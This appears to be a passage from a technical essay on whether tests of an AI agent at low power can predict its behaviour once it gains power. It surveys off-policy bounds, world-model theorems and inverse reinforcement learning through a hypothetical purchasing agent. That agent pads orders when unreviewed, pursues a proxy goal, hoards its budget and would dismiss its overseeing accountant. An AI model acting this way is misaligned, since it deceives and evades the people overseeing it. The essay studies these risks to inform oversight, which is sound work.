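*Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) uses this kind of split to judge a new decision policy from records made under an old one. It estimates the part the old records cover in the usual way and bounds the rest. Bounds that use only the lowest and highest possible values, as here, go back to Manski.

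Leaving out the unseen orders could make the company's forecast far too low. The average rate over the familiar 70 percent of target orders is about 3.2 percent, but if r is 0.5, the rate over all target orders is about 17 percent.

The company can also shrink the unseen share. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) suggests that when a system needs some affordance to do its job, its permissions should be limited so that it can't use everything the affordance makes possible. If tighter permissions cut the decisive share from 0.3 to 0.03, and the other 0.27 became high-level orders, the range would be [0.0356, 0.0656]. The best case would get worse, but the worst case would fall from 32 percent to under 7 percent without anyone learning more about the agent.

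### Assumptions that narrow the range

It seems reasonable to assume that violations never become rarer as the perceived chance of getting away with them rises. This *monotonicity* assumption makes r at least 0.05, which raises the lower end of the range to 0.0371 and leaves the upper end at 0.3221. It rules out some of the good outcomes and none of the bad ones, so it can't reassure the company.

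To lower the upper end, the company needs a cap on r. With a cap of c, the highest possible overall rate is 0.0221 + 0.3c, which is about 17 percent for a cap of 0.5 and 5.2 percent for a cap of 0.1. To promise an overall rate below 5 percent, the company would have to show that r is below 0.093, even though r concerns a level it has never observed.

Khan and colleagues derive caps from *smoothness*. They assume that the average outcome can't change by more than L times the distance between two situations. Place the four levels one step apart, and suppose the violation rate can change by at most 0.04 per step. Since it is 0.05 at the high level, it can be at most 0.09 at the decisive level. Adding monotonicity gives the following ranges:

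| Assumption about the decisive level | Lowest overall rate | Highest overall rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.21% | 32.21% |
| Rate never falls as the chance rises | 3.71% | 32.21% |
| Never falls, and changes by at most 20 percentage points per step | 3.71% | 9.71% |
| Never falls, and changes by at most 4 percentage points per step | 3.71% | 4.91% |

Khan and colleagues treat L as an adjustable parameter. Varying it shows how much each conclusion depends on the strength of the assumption, and the reader can decide which value to believe.

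Data can show that L is too small. In this example, the rate already rises by 0.04 between medium and high, so L can't be less than 0.04. In a simulation that Khan and colleagues built from a standard data set about yeast, L = 2 was compatible with the fitted model in every sample of 4,000 cases, but in only about 11 percent of samples of 10,000. But data from familiar situations can't show that L is large enough, because the biggest jump may come just beyond them.

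The answer also depends on the distance to the decisive level. If that level lies five steps beyond high instead of one, a limit of 0.04 per step allows r to reach 0.25, and the highest overall rate returns to 9.71 percent. Khan and colleagues say that knowledge of the subject should guide the choice of this distance, but nobody has an established way to measure how far an ordinary chance to cheat is from a chance to escape correction for good. Smoothness is also least believable for the kind of agent that worries people most, one that waits until success is nearly certain, because its behavior would jump between those two levels.

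Fitting a curve to the three known rates hides the same problem. A parabola through 0.001, 0.01 and 0.05 predicts 0.121 at the next level. A curve that repeats the last fivefold increase predicts 0.25, and one that levels off predicts 0.05. All three fit the data perfectly. *Discrete Choice Analysis with Machine Learning Capabilities* (2021) discusses this problem for prices, which often vary too little for the data to show how people would respond to a much higher one. Extrapolating requires an assumption that restricts the whole curve, including the part nobody has observed, and a theory should justify that assumption.

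### How much is really unseen

The decisive share of 0.3 depended on describing orders by the agent's perceived chance of getting away with a violation. If we instead describe them by the size of the budget and the absence of a reviewer, every target order is new, so the unseen share is 1 and the range runs from 0 to 1. Huang's method excludes this case because nobody in the target population would resemble anyone in the trial.

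*Identifying Representations for Intervention Extrapolation* (2023) shows formally how a better description can help. In a simple version of its model, people control a setting A, which affects an inner variable Z, which in turn affects the outcome Y:

Z = m·A + V  and  Y = ℓ(Z) + U

Here m is a fixed number, ℓ is an unknown curve, and V and U are noise that doesn't depend on A, with U averaging zero. The average outcome at an untried setting a* is the average of ℓ(m·a* + V), where V has the same distribution as before.

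Some of those values of Z may have come up already. If m is 1, A has ranged from 1 to 3, and V ranges from −2 to 2, then Z has ranged from −1 to 5. At the untried setting A = 4, Z will range from 2 to 6, so only values above 5 are new. Data from the old settings can reveal the curve between 2 and 5, with a correction if V and U are related.

This works only if A affects the outcome through Z alone. For the company, the budget would have to matter only by changing the perceived chance of getting away with a violation. That is doubtful, because an agent that ignored €50 could be tempted by €5 million at the same odds. The company could add the size of the prize to its description, but its records don't include large prizes either.

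### Further training or greater ability

If the company trains the agent further, or replaces it with a more capable model, a selection node points at the decision itself. The old records then stop being informative even about familiar situations. Let r(x) be the old violation rate at level x, and let u be a random number between 0 and 1. Consider two models of the agent:

- Model A: the agent commits a violation when u is less than r(x), both before and after the change.
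- Model B: before the change, the agent follows the same rule. Afterward it also commits a violation whenever the perceived chance is high.

Both models match every order in the records and every possible experiment on the old agent, and the selection node on the decision allows both. With target shares of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7, Model A gives an overall rate of 3.71 percent, while Model B gives 70.21 percent. Other models could give any rate from 0 to 100 percent. With the same shares, missing overlap left 30 percent of the orders unaccounted for, whereas here the old data do not constrain the rate for any of the orders.

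It might seem paranoid to suppose that training would change the rule so much. But training exists to change the rule, and it does so in response to what actions achieve. Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. Their example is a mouse that starts in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy and it slips the wrong way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. By going right, the mouse gets the cheese with probability

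0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7

If the cheese usually moves to the left instead, so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, going right succeeds 30 percent of the time. A mouse that learns of the change before fixing its policy will switch to the left and get back to 70 percent. If the change comes after the mouse has fixed its policy, the mouse will keep going right.

Giving more resources to an agent with fixed weights resembles a change made after the policy is fixed, although an agent that reads about its new budget may already have a rule for responding to such news. Retraining the agent with the new resources is a change made before the policy is fixed. Kenton and colleagues note that a frozen policy usually won't adapt to a change, but the process that trained it would. They compare the frozen policy to a thermostat, which won't adapt if someone converts the heater into a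 cooler, though its designers would have built it differently had they known.

Causal modelers commonly assume that one mechanism can change while the others stay fixed. Kenton and colleagues instead draw arrows between mechanisms, so that moving the cheese changes the mouse's decision rule. If the company trains its agent on purchases with larger payoffs, the change in consequences can likewise change the agent's decision rule. A modeler who put a selection node only on consequences would miss the change in the decision rule.

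The company can recover some predictive power in two ways. The simpler one is to collect target data by testing the new agent on small, reviewed orders, which gives fresh violation rates for familiar situations. If the weights then stay fixed while the company adds resources, the missing overlap is the only remaining obstacle to prediction. This supports Carlsmith's advice to raise capabilities before opening up options.

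The other way relies on some inner structure that survives training. Suppose the agent first forms an estimate z of its chance of getting away with a violation, and z then determines how often it commits one. If training improves the estimate but leaves the second step alone, the selection node points only at z, and

P*(violation) = Σ_z P(violation | z) · P*(z)

The first factor comes from the old records. The company could get the second by measuring how the new model assesses the situations it will face. It would need to find z in both models and have grounds to believe that the second step had not changed. The old agent's behavior can't provide those grounds, as Models A and B show.

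Testing a series of models gives the company some evidence about how decisions vary with ability, which a single model's record can't provide because it covers only one level of ability. But the next model will usually be more capable than all the earlier ones, so the company would again be extrapolating beyond its data.

### Why new actions are harder than new situations

The decisive level was new, but the agent could break the spending rules at other levels too. The records contained violation rates at those levels, and we could use smoothness to derive a limit on r from them. Now suppose the larger budget lets the agent buy a controlling stake in one of its suppliers. It could not have done this in any situation in the records.

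The smoothness bound of Khan and colleagues starts from an observed value and allows for a certain amount of change with distance. If nobody has ever offered the agent this action, there is no such value, and their assumption about similar situations can't help. The company would need an assumption about similar *actions*, for example that buying a stake is enough like signing a long contract. Khan and colleagues cite work by others that makes such assumptions.

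A new action can also change how often the agent takes old ones. The probabilities of the agent's possible actions in a situation must add up to 1, so if it sometimes takes the new action, it must take at least one other action less often. The old records don't show which. An agent that always chooses the action it ranks highest might abandon its usual choice entirely. Park and Lee formalize part of this by separating the variables a learner can set from those it can't. Removing a restriction never lowers the best result the learner can achieve, and it may make a different action the best one.

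Economists have long treated this as a separate problem. Heckman distinguishes applying a known intervention in a new environment from forecasting the effects of one that nobody has ever experienced. He calls the second task the most ambitious problem in policy evaluation. According to *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023), applying a known intervention elsewhere requires saying which parts of the theoretical model stay the same, while forecasting an unprecedented one typically requires a much more detailed model. In lecture slides also titled *Econometric Causality*, Heckman (2023) says that such a model has to contain ingredients never previously experienced.

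Such forecasts are still possible. Heckman remarks that economic policy analysts have to make them daily, and in *Interview with James Heckman* he credits Richard Quandt and Daniel McFadden with showing him that economists could forecast demand for goods that had never existed. The idea is to describe a good by characteristics people already respond to. A new train line, for example, can be described by its price, travel time and frequency, and travelers' choices among buses and cars show how much they care about each.

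The company could describe the purchase of a supplier in the same way, by its cost, expected savings, visibility and reversibility. If the agent's past choices show how it weighs these features, they give some evidence of how it would treat an action it has never taken. The approach fails if the action matters to the agent for a reason that never arose in the records, such as freedom from later correction. The company also needs to know what the agent expects the purchase to do. Two agents with identical records may choose differently if one expects the purchase to lower prices and the other expects it to put the accounts beyond anyone's reach.

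## Predicting a system from its behavior and an assumed world model

Even when an agent's recorded behavior fits several different expectations, it may still narrow down what the agent will do. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) calculate how much an observer can predict. They assume that a system has a *world model*, an internal representation, explicit or implied, of what its actions would cause, and that it picks the decision that scores best according to that model. The observer can't see the model but can discard every candidate model that conflicts with the data. If all the remaining candidates rank one decision below some alternative, the system won't take that decision, even in a setting it has never been in.

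### Grounding and the preference gap

Bellot and colleagues represent the world model as a structural causal model. A *belief* is any probability derived from this model, such as an 80 percent chance that a certain order will cut costs. The model only has to reproduce the system's choices, so it need not describe how the system works inside.

The system maximizes its *utility* Y, a number from 0 to 1. The observer can see Y in the data, perhaps because it is the training signal, and also knows what follows from each decision in the source setting. Four definitions connect this knowledge to the target:

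- **Grounding.** A system is grounded in a setting if, for every available decision, its world model predicts the same distribution of consequences that would really follow there. This is an assumption, most plausible for a system that learned by trial and error in that setting.
- **Preference gap.** The gap of decision a over decision b is the average utility the system's world model predicts for a, minus what it predicts for b. It lies between −1 and 1.
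- **Weak predictability.** The observer can rule out at least one decision, because some alternative has a positive gap over it in every world model that fits the data.
- **Strong predictability.** The observer can rule out all decisions but one.

Weak predictability is enough for a safety guarantee if the excluded decision is the dangerous one.

### One set of data, two world models

In Bellot and colleagues' main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments A and B for a disease that blood pressure also influences. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart. Doctors want to use the AI for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes blood pressure at level 1.

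The table gives each type's outcome under A and then under B. The last two columns come from two different world models.

| Patient type | Usual blood pressure | Usual outcome (A / B) | Model 1, pressure fixed at 1 (A / B) | Model 2, pressure fixed at 1 (A / B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | bad / good | bad / good | bad / good |
| 2 | 0 | bad / good | bad / bad | good / bad |
| 3 | 0 | good / bad | bad / good | good / bad |
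| 4 | 1 | good / good | good / good | good / good |
| 5 | 0 | bad / bad | bad / good | good / bad |

Both models reproduce everything seen in the source, where treatment B gives good outcomes 60 percent of the time and treatment A 40 percent. Once the second drug holds blood pressure at level 1, B gives good outcomes 80 percent of the time and A 20 percent under Model 1, but under Model 2 A gives 80 percent and B 40. A grounded AI could have either model, so nobody can tell which treatment it will choose.

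Types 1 and 4 already had blood pressure at level 1, so the drug changes nothing for them. The other 60 percent of patients could respond in any way. In the worst case for B, they all do well under A and badly under B. Then A succeeds in 80 percent of all patients and B in 40, so the preference gap of B over A is −0.4. In the worst case for A, they all do well under B and badly under A. Then A succeeds in 20 percent and B in 100, so the gap of A over B is −0.8. Since both minimums are negative, the observer can't rule out either treatment. The data still narrow the possibilities, because without them each gap could have been as low as −1.

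### When an observer can rule out a decision

Theorem 1 turns this worst-case reasoning into a general test. Suppose someone forces a variable into state z, and the system sees context c. Let P_a(z) be how often z occurred in the source under decision a, and E_a[Y | c, z] the average utility that followed when c and z occurred together. The smallest possible preference gap of a over b is

L = E_a[Y | c, z] · P_a(c, z) / (P_a(c, z) + 1 − P_a(z)) − (E_b[Y | c, z] · P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z)) / (P_b(c, z) + 1 − P_b(z))

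The first fraction in L assumes the worst outcomes the data allow for decision a, and the second assumes the best for decision b. A grounded system is weakly predictable if and only if L is above zero for some pair of decisions, in which case the observer can rule out b. If L is zero or less for every pair, Bellot and colleagues can construct a set of world models that all fit the data, with no single decision inferior in every model.

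The formula becomes much simpler if there is no further context and z is equally common under both decisions. Write p for how often z occurred and g for how much better a did than b when it occurred. Then

L = p · g − (1 − p) = p(1 + g) − 1

In the medical example, 40 percent of patients had blood pressure at level 1. Among them, B always succeeded and A succeeded half the time. So p = 0.4, g = 0.5 and L = −0.4, as before.

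### A high-power state

The calculations here apply the theorem to a gain in power, which Bellot and colleagues don't do. Let z be the state in which nobody can detect or undo a violation of the purchasing agent's spending rules, a the decision to place an honest order, and b the decision to place a padded one.

If z never occurred in the source, p is zero and L is −1, the lowest value a preference gap can have. The data then rule out nothing about the agent's choice in that state, however many orders they contain. (Strictly, zero is a limiting case, because the theorem requires every combination of values to have some chance of occurring.)

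A little experience of the high-power state hardly helps. The observer can rule out padding only if

p > 1 / (1 + g)

Even at the largest possible gap, g = 1, the state must have occurred in more than half of all source cases. With g = 0.5 the threshold is two thirds, and with g = 0.1 it is 91 percent. If 1 percent of orders were impossible to correct, L could not exceed −0.98. A company relying on this theorem would have to test the agent mostly in the high-power state, which defeats the purpose of testing at low power.

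The condition is even stricter for a specific context c, where it becomes P(c, z) · g > 1 − P(z). If a type of order makes up a tenth of the cases in state z, then z must have occurred more than about 91 percent of the time, even if g = 1.

The threshold is so high because the theorem allows any hidden connection between z and the outcome. The few orders that went unreviewed may have been unusual, like the office supplies in the earlier example, and the agent may expect other orders to turn out differently.

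The formula also omits how often the agent chose each decision, which people usually rely on, and includes only the decisions' consequences. Once we assume that the agent is grounded and maximizes a known Y, its choices in the source follow from those consequences, so observing them adds nothing. Under these assumptions, all we can learn from 10,000 honest orders is what effects honest orders have. To apply the theorem, we also need to know the effects of padded orders, which we can't learn from the honest ones.

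The theorem also requires g to be positive, so honest orders must bring the agent more utility than padded ones even when nobody can detect or undo the padding. If the agent's utility is *reported* savings, padding may well score higher, and the theorem could then rule out honesty instead.

### Several environments, and vaguer changes

Theorem 2 covers systems grounded in several environments, including some where experimenters have fixed parts of z. Its bounds are never looser than those from a single environment. Suppose z means "large and unreviewed", such orders make up 10 percent of the source, and g = 0.8. Then L = 0.1 × 1.8 − 1 = −0.82. The company then sets up a test environment without reviews, where 60 percent of orders are large. If g is the same there, L = 0.6 × 1.8 − 1 = 0.08, so the company can rule out padding.

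But most orders in the new environment were large and unreviewed, so the company had already granted the power it was asking about. The theorem always requires this, because L can be positive only if the full combination z occurs in more than half of cases in at least one environment. Separate tests of large reviewed orders and small unreviewed ones would not be enough.

Under Theorem 3, the observer is worse off if the agent learns that some part of its environment will change but not how. Every preference gap could then be as low as −1, whatever the data, so the observer can rule out nothing. An agent told only that its role is about to expand is in roughly this position.

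Theorem 4 shows that some of this loss is recoverable if the agent and the observer both know how common each situation will be in the target. Bellot and colleagues' example is a move from young patients to older ones, which raises the share with blood pressure at level 1 from 40 to 90 percent for unknown reasons. The gap of B over A is then at least

1 − (2 − 0.4 − 0.2) / 0.9 ≈ −0.56

Here 0.4 is the share of source patients who had level 1 and did well under B, and 0.2 is the share who had level 1 and did badly under A. The corresponding bound for A over B is −1. If the share with level 1 rose to 100 percent, the bounds would return to −0.4 and −0.8.

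In the simple case above, Theorem 4 can rule out a decision only if t > 2 − p(1 + g), where t is how common z will be in the target. Since t is at most 1, p(1 + g) must still exceed 1. Knowing that the agent will often be in the high-power state therefore doesn't make up for having rarely seen it there. The theorem gives only a sufficient condition, so the agent may be predictable even when that condition isn't met.

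Some of a system's beliefs can't be inferred from its behavior even when the setting stays the same. Bellot and colleagues consider whether a system believes a person would have done equally well in a different protected group. Whatever the data, the difference the system expects could lie anywhere in a range of width 1. Behavior alone therefore can't show whether a system regards its decisions as fair in this sense.

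### Relaxing the assumptions

Real systems don't have perfect world models or maximize exactly the utility that people measure. Bellot and colleagues recalculate the medical example under weaker assumptions:

| Assumption about the medical AI | Smallest gap, B over A | Smallest gap, A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Exact grounding, known utility | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| World model off by up to 0.1 in total probability | −0.55 | −0.88 |
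| Proxy goal met in at least 90% of good outcomes | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Proxy goal with no known relation to the outcome | −1 | −1 |

**Approximate grounding.** The figures −0.55 and −0.88 come from sampling distributions close to the true one and keeping the worst result. Random samples can miss the extreme case. Shifting the full 0.1 of probability against the preferred treatment gives −0.6 and −0.9, so the real loss is slightly larger than the sampled figures.

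The AI may have learned to pursue a proxy goal Y* that only correlates with Y. If it counts at least 90 percent of truly good outcomes as good, the gap of B over A is at least 0.9 × 0.4 − 1 = −0.64. This kind of bound can never rise above zero, so it can never rule out a decision, because the assumption doesn't limit how often the AI counts a *bad* outcome as good. That is the dangerous case, as with Arbital's smile maximizer and heroin. If we also assume that the AI counts at most 10 percent of bad outcomes as good, the bound improves to −0.46. Such limits can rule out decisions when z is common enough, but someone has to justify them without seeing Y*.

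**Bounded rationality.** An agent may notice only differences in utility larger than some amount λ. The observer can then rule out b only if L exceeds λ instead of zero. With λ = 0.1 and the largest possible gap, the high-power state must have occurred in more than 55 percent of cases. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) models an agent's limits in more detail. Its agents act optimally given biased beliefs and limited memory, and in simulations its method recovered those limits from fewer than 100 steps of behavior.

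**Known causal structure.** Bellot and colleagues prove that the bounds tighten if, within groups defined by some measured variable, no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and the outcome. In the extreme case, where the AI's world model contains no hidden common cause, fixing blood pressure at level 1 would give all patients the success rates already seen at that level, 100 percent for B and 50 percent for A. The gap would be exactly 0.5, so the observer could rule out A even though only 40 percent of source patients were at level 1.

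This gives the company another reason to skip some reviews at random, as in the cloud-computing example. If the agent's world model also treats the skipping as random, the "more than half" requirement no longer applies, and any positive share of unreviewed orders is enough in principle, given enough data. Random skipping still works only for powers the company is willing to grant.

### Must a capable agent have a world model?

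All of this assumes that the system has a world model. Several theorems support this assumption, at least for capable agents. Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) that an agent must have learned an approximate causal model of its environment if it can make good decisions under a large enough set of changes to that environment. If the agent always decides optimally, the model is exact.

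Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, explains the proof through an agent's choice between two treatments. In a version with numbers, treatment B cures 30 percent of all patients, while A works only in patients with a certain hidden trait. Experimenters vary the share of patients with the trait and tell the agent each value. If the agent switches from B to A when the share reaches one third, it must expect A to cure 90 percent of patients with the trait, because 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. If it switches at one half, it must expect 60 percent. Experimenters who know the agent's utility can work out its whole causal model from enough of these switching points.

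Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, replace changes of environment with changes of goal. Their agent receives goals made up of as many as n steps, and it achieves each at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent would. To find the probability P that some action has a certain result, they offer the agent a choice: bring about the result at most k times in a series of attempts, or more than k times. The value of k at which the agent changes its choice shows how likely the result is. The estimate is off by at most

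√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

An agent that completes 101-step tasks at half the best possible success rate must have a world model that estimates a 50 percent chance to within 10 percentage points. For an event with a 1 percent chance, the permitted error is about 2 points, so the model could omit the event entirely. This matters for predictions about power because opportunities to escape correction should be rare in a well-supervised source setting. Agents that optimize only for the immediate next result need no such model.

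Richens and colleagues also show that an agent needs strictly more causal knowledge to adapt to new environments than to pursue new goals in a familiar one. It can excel at varied tasks in the source environment and still lack the knowledge it would need when that environment changes, such as when reviews stop.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and don't see the full state of their environment. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes the performance requirement to good performance on average. An observer can recover from such an agent's choices what would follow from each action, but generally not what would have happened in a past case had the agent acted differently. Nayebi also points out that to perform well, an agent needs to make only the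 distinctions that its tasks test. Success on small, reviewed orders therefore gives no assurance that the agent has an accurate model of large, unreviewed ones.

So these theorems make grounding more credible in the source, where the agent has shown its competence, but little more credible in the target. They also show only that an agent's choices contain the information in a world model. Richens and colleagues state that their proof doesn't show the agent uses that information to plan.

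### Assumptions about the agent

Bellot and colleagues' theory assumes that an AI maximizes expected utility. They acknowledge that its predictions would change if developers trained the AI never to take harmful actions, whatever their expected utility. For example, the theory would predict that Carlsmith's agent, which rejects any action involving lying, lies whenever lying has the highest expected utility. The theory also assumes unlimited data and excludes feedback loops, although an agent that acts over months changes its own later options. Levine lists as an open question how many experiments are needed for the related problem of recovering a causal model from choices.

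A language model might give one probability when asked a question and act on another. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) sets up a test for this, which infers one belief from some of a model's responses, such as its answers to questions about probability, and checks how well that belief predicts the model's decisions, including under new instructions and in new subject areas. If a system failed this test, no single world model would describe its behavior, and the theorems would not apply.

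**Grounding for untried decisions.** An agent gets feedback only on the actions it takes. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) describes a *steady state*, in which an agent takes the action that is best according to its causal beliefs, and the result is consistent with those beliefs. The agent then has no reason to revise them, even if they are wrong about other actions. A purchasing agent that has always been honest may therefore be badly mistaken about what padding an order would lead to. Grounding rules this out because it requires the agent to be right about what every available decision would lead to.

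**A fixed set of decisions.** Suppose the larger budget also lets the agent buy a stake in a supplier. If the company had already shown that honest orders beat padded ones in the target, that result still holds, because the new option doesn't change how the two compare. But the company can't rule out that the agent will buy the stake, since the data allow that purchase's expected utility to be as high as 1. New options therefore eliminate strong predictability but can leave weak predictability intact.

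**Observed utility.** The theorems assume that Y is known and only the world model is unknown. In practice both are unknown, and Levine notes that behavior alone can't determine both without further assumptions. For example, an agent that never touches the company's reserve account may value the company's money, or it may want the money for something else and expect the bank to block the transfer.

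## Inferring a goal that holds in a new environment

Bellot and colleagues assume that the observer knows what an agent wants but not what it believes. Other researchers instead assume that the agent knows how its environment works, and try to infer its goal. This approach is attractive because a goal might stay the same even when gaining power completely changes the agent's behavior. A purchasing agent that wants to cut costs might compare prices for printer paper when it has €500, and renegotiate the company's energy contract when it has €50 million. Someone who knew the goal could have predicted both, even though the records of the small orders contain nothing about energy contracts.

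*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to recover an agent's *reward function* from its behavior. A reward function assigns points to each action in each state of the environment, and the agent tries to collect as many points as it can. Researchers call the observed agent an "expert", even if it is a simple simulated program.

### Two goals that look the same at low power

Suppose an agent can either fill an order or leave it unfilled. Consider two goals it might have:

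- **Finish the task:** it gets one point for filling the order.
- **Hold resources:** it gets one point for having a budget next month.

At low power, the company renews the budget only if the agent fills the order, so filling it earns one point under either goal. At high power, the agent controls the accounts, so nobody can take the budget away, but filling the order uses it up. An agent whose goal is to finish the task still fills the order, while one whose goal is to hold resources does not.

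Most theorems in this field assume that the agent is slightly random. It chooses each option with probability proportional to exp(points/λ), where a larger λ means more randomness. With λ = 0.5, the agents fill the following shares of orders:

| Goal | Low power | High power |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the task | 88% | 88% |
| Hold resources | 88% | 12% |

The low-power rates are exactly equal, so no number of low-power orders can distinguish the two goals.

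Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, state the general problem, building on earlier work by Haoyang Cao and others. Let d(a | s) be the agent's rule, as before, and T(s′ | s, a) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. The discount factor γ is the weight the agent gives to the next step relative to the present one. Pick any number v(s) for each state. The agent's rule is then optimal for the reward

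r(s, a) = λ log d(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) · v(s′)

Raising v(s) by 1 gives the agent an extra point in state s but deducts the expected value of that point from the actions that lead there. These changes cancel, so the agent's choices stay the same. The two goals in the example differ in this way, since one rewards filling the order and the other rewards having the budget that comes from filling it.

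### What a second environment adds

Let k be the amount by which filling an order raises the chance of having a budget next month. At low power k = 1, and at high power k = −1. If the agent gives weight w to filling orders and weight h to holding resources, filling an order is worth w + kh to it. We can infer this sum from the share of orders it fills, but a single environment gives only one equation for the two unknowns, w and h.

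The company can get another equation by renewing the budget whatever the agent does, which makes k = 0. An agent that only wants to finish the task still fills 88 percent of orders, while one that only wants resources fills 50 percent. The company can now solve for w and h and predict what the agent would do at k = −1, without handing over the accounts. None of the earlier methods allowed such a prediction, and the rest of the literature is largely about the conditions under which this one works.

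Rolland and colleagues give the general condition for two environments that have the same states and actions but differ in what the actions lead to. Each environment has its own unknown v, so N states give 2N unknowns. The two resulting formulas for the reward must agree for every state and action. Let Tₐ be the matrix of transition probabilities for action a in the first environment, Tₐ′ the same for the second, and I the identity matrix. Put the blocks

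[ I − γTₐ , I − γ′Tₐ′ ]

on top of one another, one for each action. The two environments determine the reward, up to adding the same constant everywhere, if and only if the resulting matrix has *rank* 2N − 1, meaning that it contains that many independent columns. The missing one corresponds to the constant, which never affects a choice.

The condition is often easy to meet. Rolland and colleagues generated random environments with 18 states and five actions, and the rank was the required 35 in all 100 trials. On a grid of 100 squares, changing how often a move went astray was enough. Even a single environment can be enough if the observer sees two experts that have the same goal but plan different distances ahead.

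### Goals about things the agent cannot affect

Observing an agent in more environments can't fully identify its goal if some variable changes independently of everything the agent does. Rolland and colleagues prove this for *exogenous* variables, such as the weather or the stock market, whose next value depends only on their present one. Adding a bonus for every sunny day wouldn't change the agent's choices, because the agent can't affect the weather, so its behavior can't reveal whether its goal includes that bonus.

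The presence of the accountant could be such a variable in the purchasing agent's tests. If the company decides each month whether to employ one, the agent's choices show how it acts with and without an accountant, but not whether it would prefer to have none. That preference has no effect until the agent has enough power to dismiss the accountant. Tests of an agent with little power can therefore miss a goal that the agent is not yet able to act on.

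A developer doesn't always need the full reward function, though. Rolland and colleagues also show when every reward that fits expert behavior in two environments will produce an optimal policy in a third. This happens exactly when watching an expert in the third environment would not narrow down the reward any further. Checking this requires only the transition probabilities, so in principle a developer could do it before giving the agent any new power.

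Their simulated examples show how much this can achieve. In one, an agent moved around a grid while being pushed by wind it couldn't affect. The reward remained undetermined, but after observing four experts under different distributions of wind direction, the researchers could train an optimal agent for winds they had never used. In another, a firm chose how much to invest while its productivity fluctuated. The rank was 552 instead of the required 799, yet observing experts under mild fluctuations was enough to predict investment under fluctuations at least 15 times as large. In both examples, the exogenous variable stayed outside the agent's control in the new environment, so they don't cover an agent that gains control of its own oversight.

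### How different the environments have to be

The rank condition assumes that the observer knows the expert's exact probabilities. With a finite record, two environments can satisfy it and still be useless in practice. Suppose the company's second test makes k = 0.9 instead of 0, which satisfies the condition because k is not 1. The agent that wants resources then fills 85.8 percent of orders, and the one that wants to finish the task fills 88.1 percent. Telling them apart with at most a 5 percent chance of mistaking either one for the other takes about 2,400 orders, compared with 16 when k = 0.

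Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore replace exact recovery with a tolerance. Suppose someone infers a reward r̂ when the true one is r. In a new environment P, let V(r) be the score, measured by the *true* reward, of the policy that is best for r, and V(r̂) the score of the policy that is best for r̂. The inferred reward is *ε-transferable* to a set of environments if

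V(r) − V(r̂) ≤ ε

in every one of them. Because the score adds up everything the agent does, a small ε still leaves room for a rare choice that the inferred goal predicts badly.

In their counterexample, an agent moves between two states, 0 and 1, and wants to be in state 1. In the first environment, its actions make no difference to where it goes next. In the second, they make a small difference β, and only from state 0. The rank condition holds for any β above zero. Yet a reward that penalizes state 1, the opposite of the true reward, fits the first environment perfectly and the second almost perfectly. In a third environment, the agent can choose to stay in state 1. The expert tends to stay, while an agent trained on the inferred reward tends to leave.

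Each environment hides certain changes to the reward, namely those that come from changing v. Geometrically, the hidden changes form a subspace, like a plane through the origin. The rank condition says that the planes of the two environments have nothing in common except the harmless constant. But if the planes are nearly parallel, a large error in the reward can lie close to both. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour measure this by an angle θ between them, called the second principal angle. If each expert is within ε̂ of optimal according to the inferred reward, that reward is ε-transferable to every environment with the same states and actions, with

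ε = ε̂ / (C · sin²(θ/2))

where C depends on the problem. When θ is small, halving it makes the guaranteed error four times as large. They also prove that a reward inferred from a single environment carries over to environments close enough to it, but a gain in power that reverses what an action leads to is not a small change.

The constants in the error bound are discouragingly large. If rewards are at most 1, λ = 1 and γ = 0.9, one factor is e²⁰, or about 485 million. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour stress that this is a worst case and may be improvable, and in their tests on a windy grid, transfer improved as the winds facing the two experts became more different. The bound also gets worse as the expert becomes less random. With λ = 0.1, the two agents in the k = 0.9 test would fill 99.995 and 99.988 percent of orders, so it can be hard to tell from a very reliable agent's record why it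 is reliable. Setting k = 0 solves this too, since the agent that wants only resources would still fill just half of its orders.

### Goals and mistakes

All of these results assume that the agent pursues its reward competently, apart from some random noise. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They describe an agent by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behavior and contains all of the agent's skill and biases. The observer sees only the behavior p(R), which any reward can produce if paired with a suitable planner. For example, an agent that always saves the company money may want to save money and plan well, or it may want to waste money and plan so badly that it saves instead.

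Armstrong and Mindermann show that Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations, can't be the whole reason nobody would believe the explanation with the hopeless waster. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that specifies both planner and reward. Putting a minus sign in front of the reward and having the planner reverse it turns the sensible explanation into the absurd one, with almost no extra code. Some other odd explanations are close to the simplest possible, such as an agent that has no goal and just behaves this way, or one whose only goal is to do whatever it does. Observing the agent in more environments doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows its behavior completely.

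They also argue, less formally, that the explanation people would find reasonable is *more* complex than these, because it has to specify which of an agent's habits are biases. Critics reply that a complex explanation may still be the simplest way to generate the behavior, and that similar reasoning would prevent physicists from separating the laws of nature from the universe's initial conditions. The first reply seems fair, but it does not address the sign reversal. As for the second, physicists can be content with predicting events, but the division into goal and planner matters even to someone who can already predict everything the agent will do.

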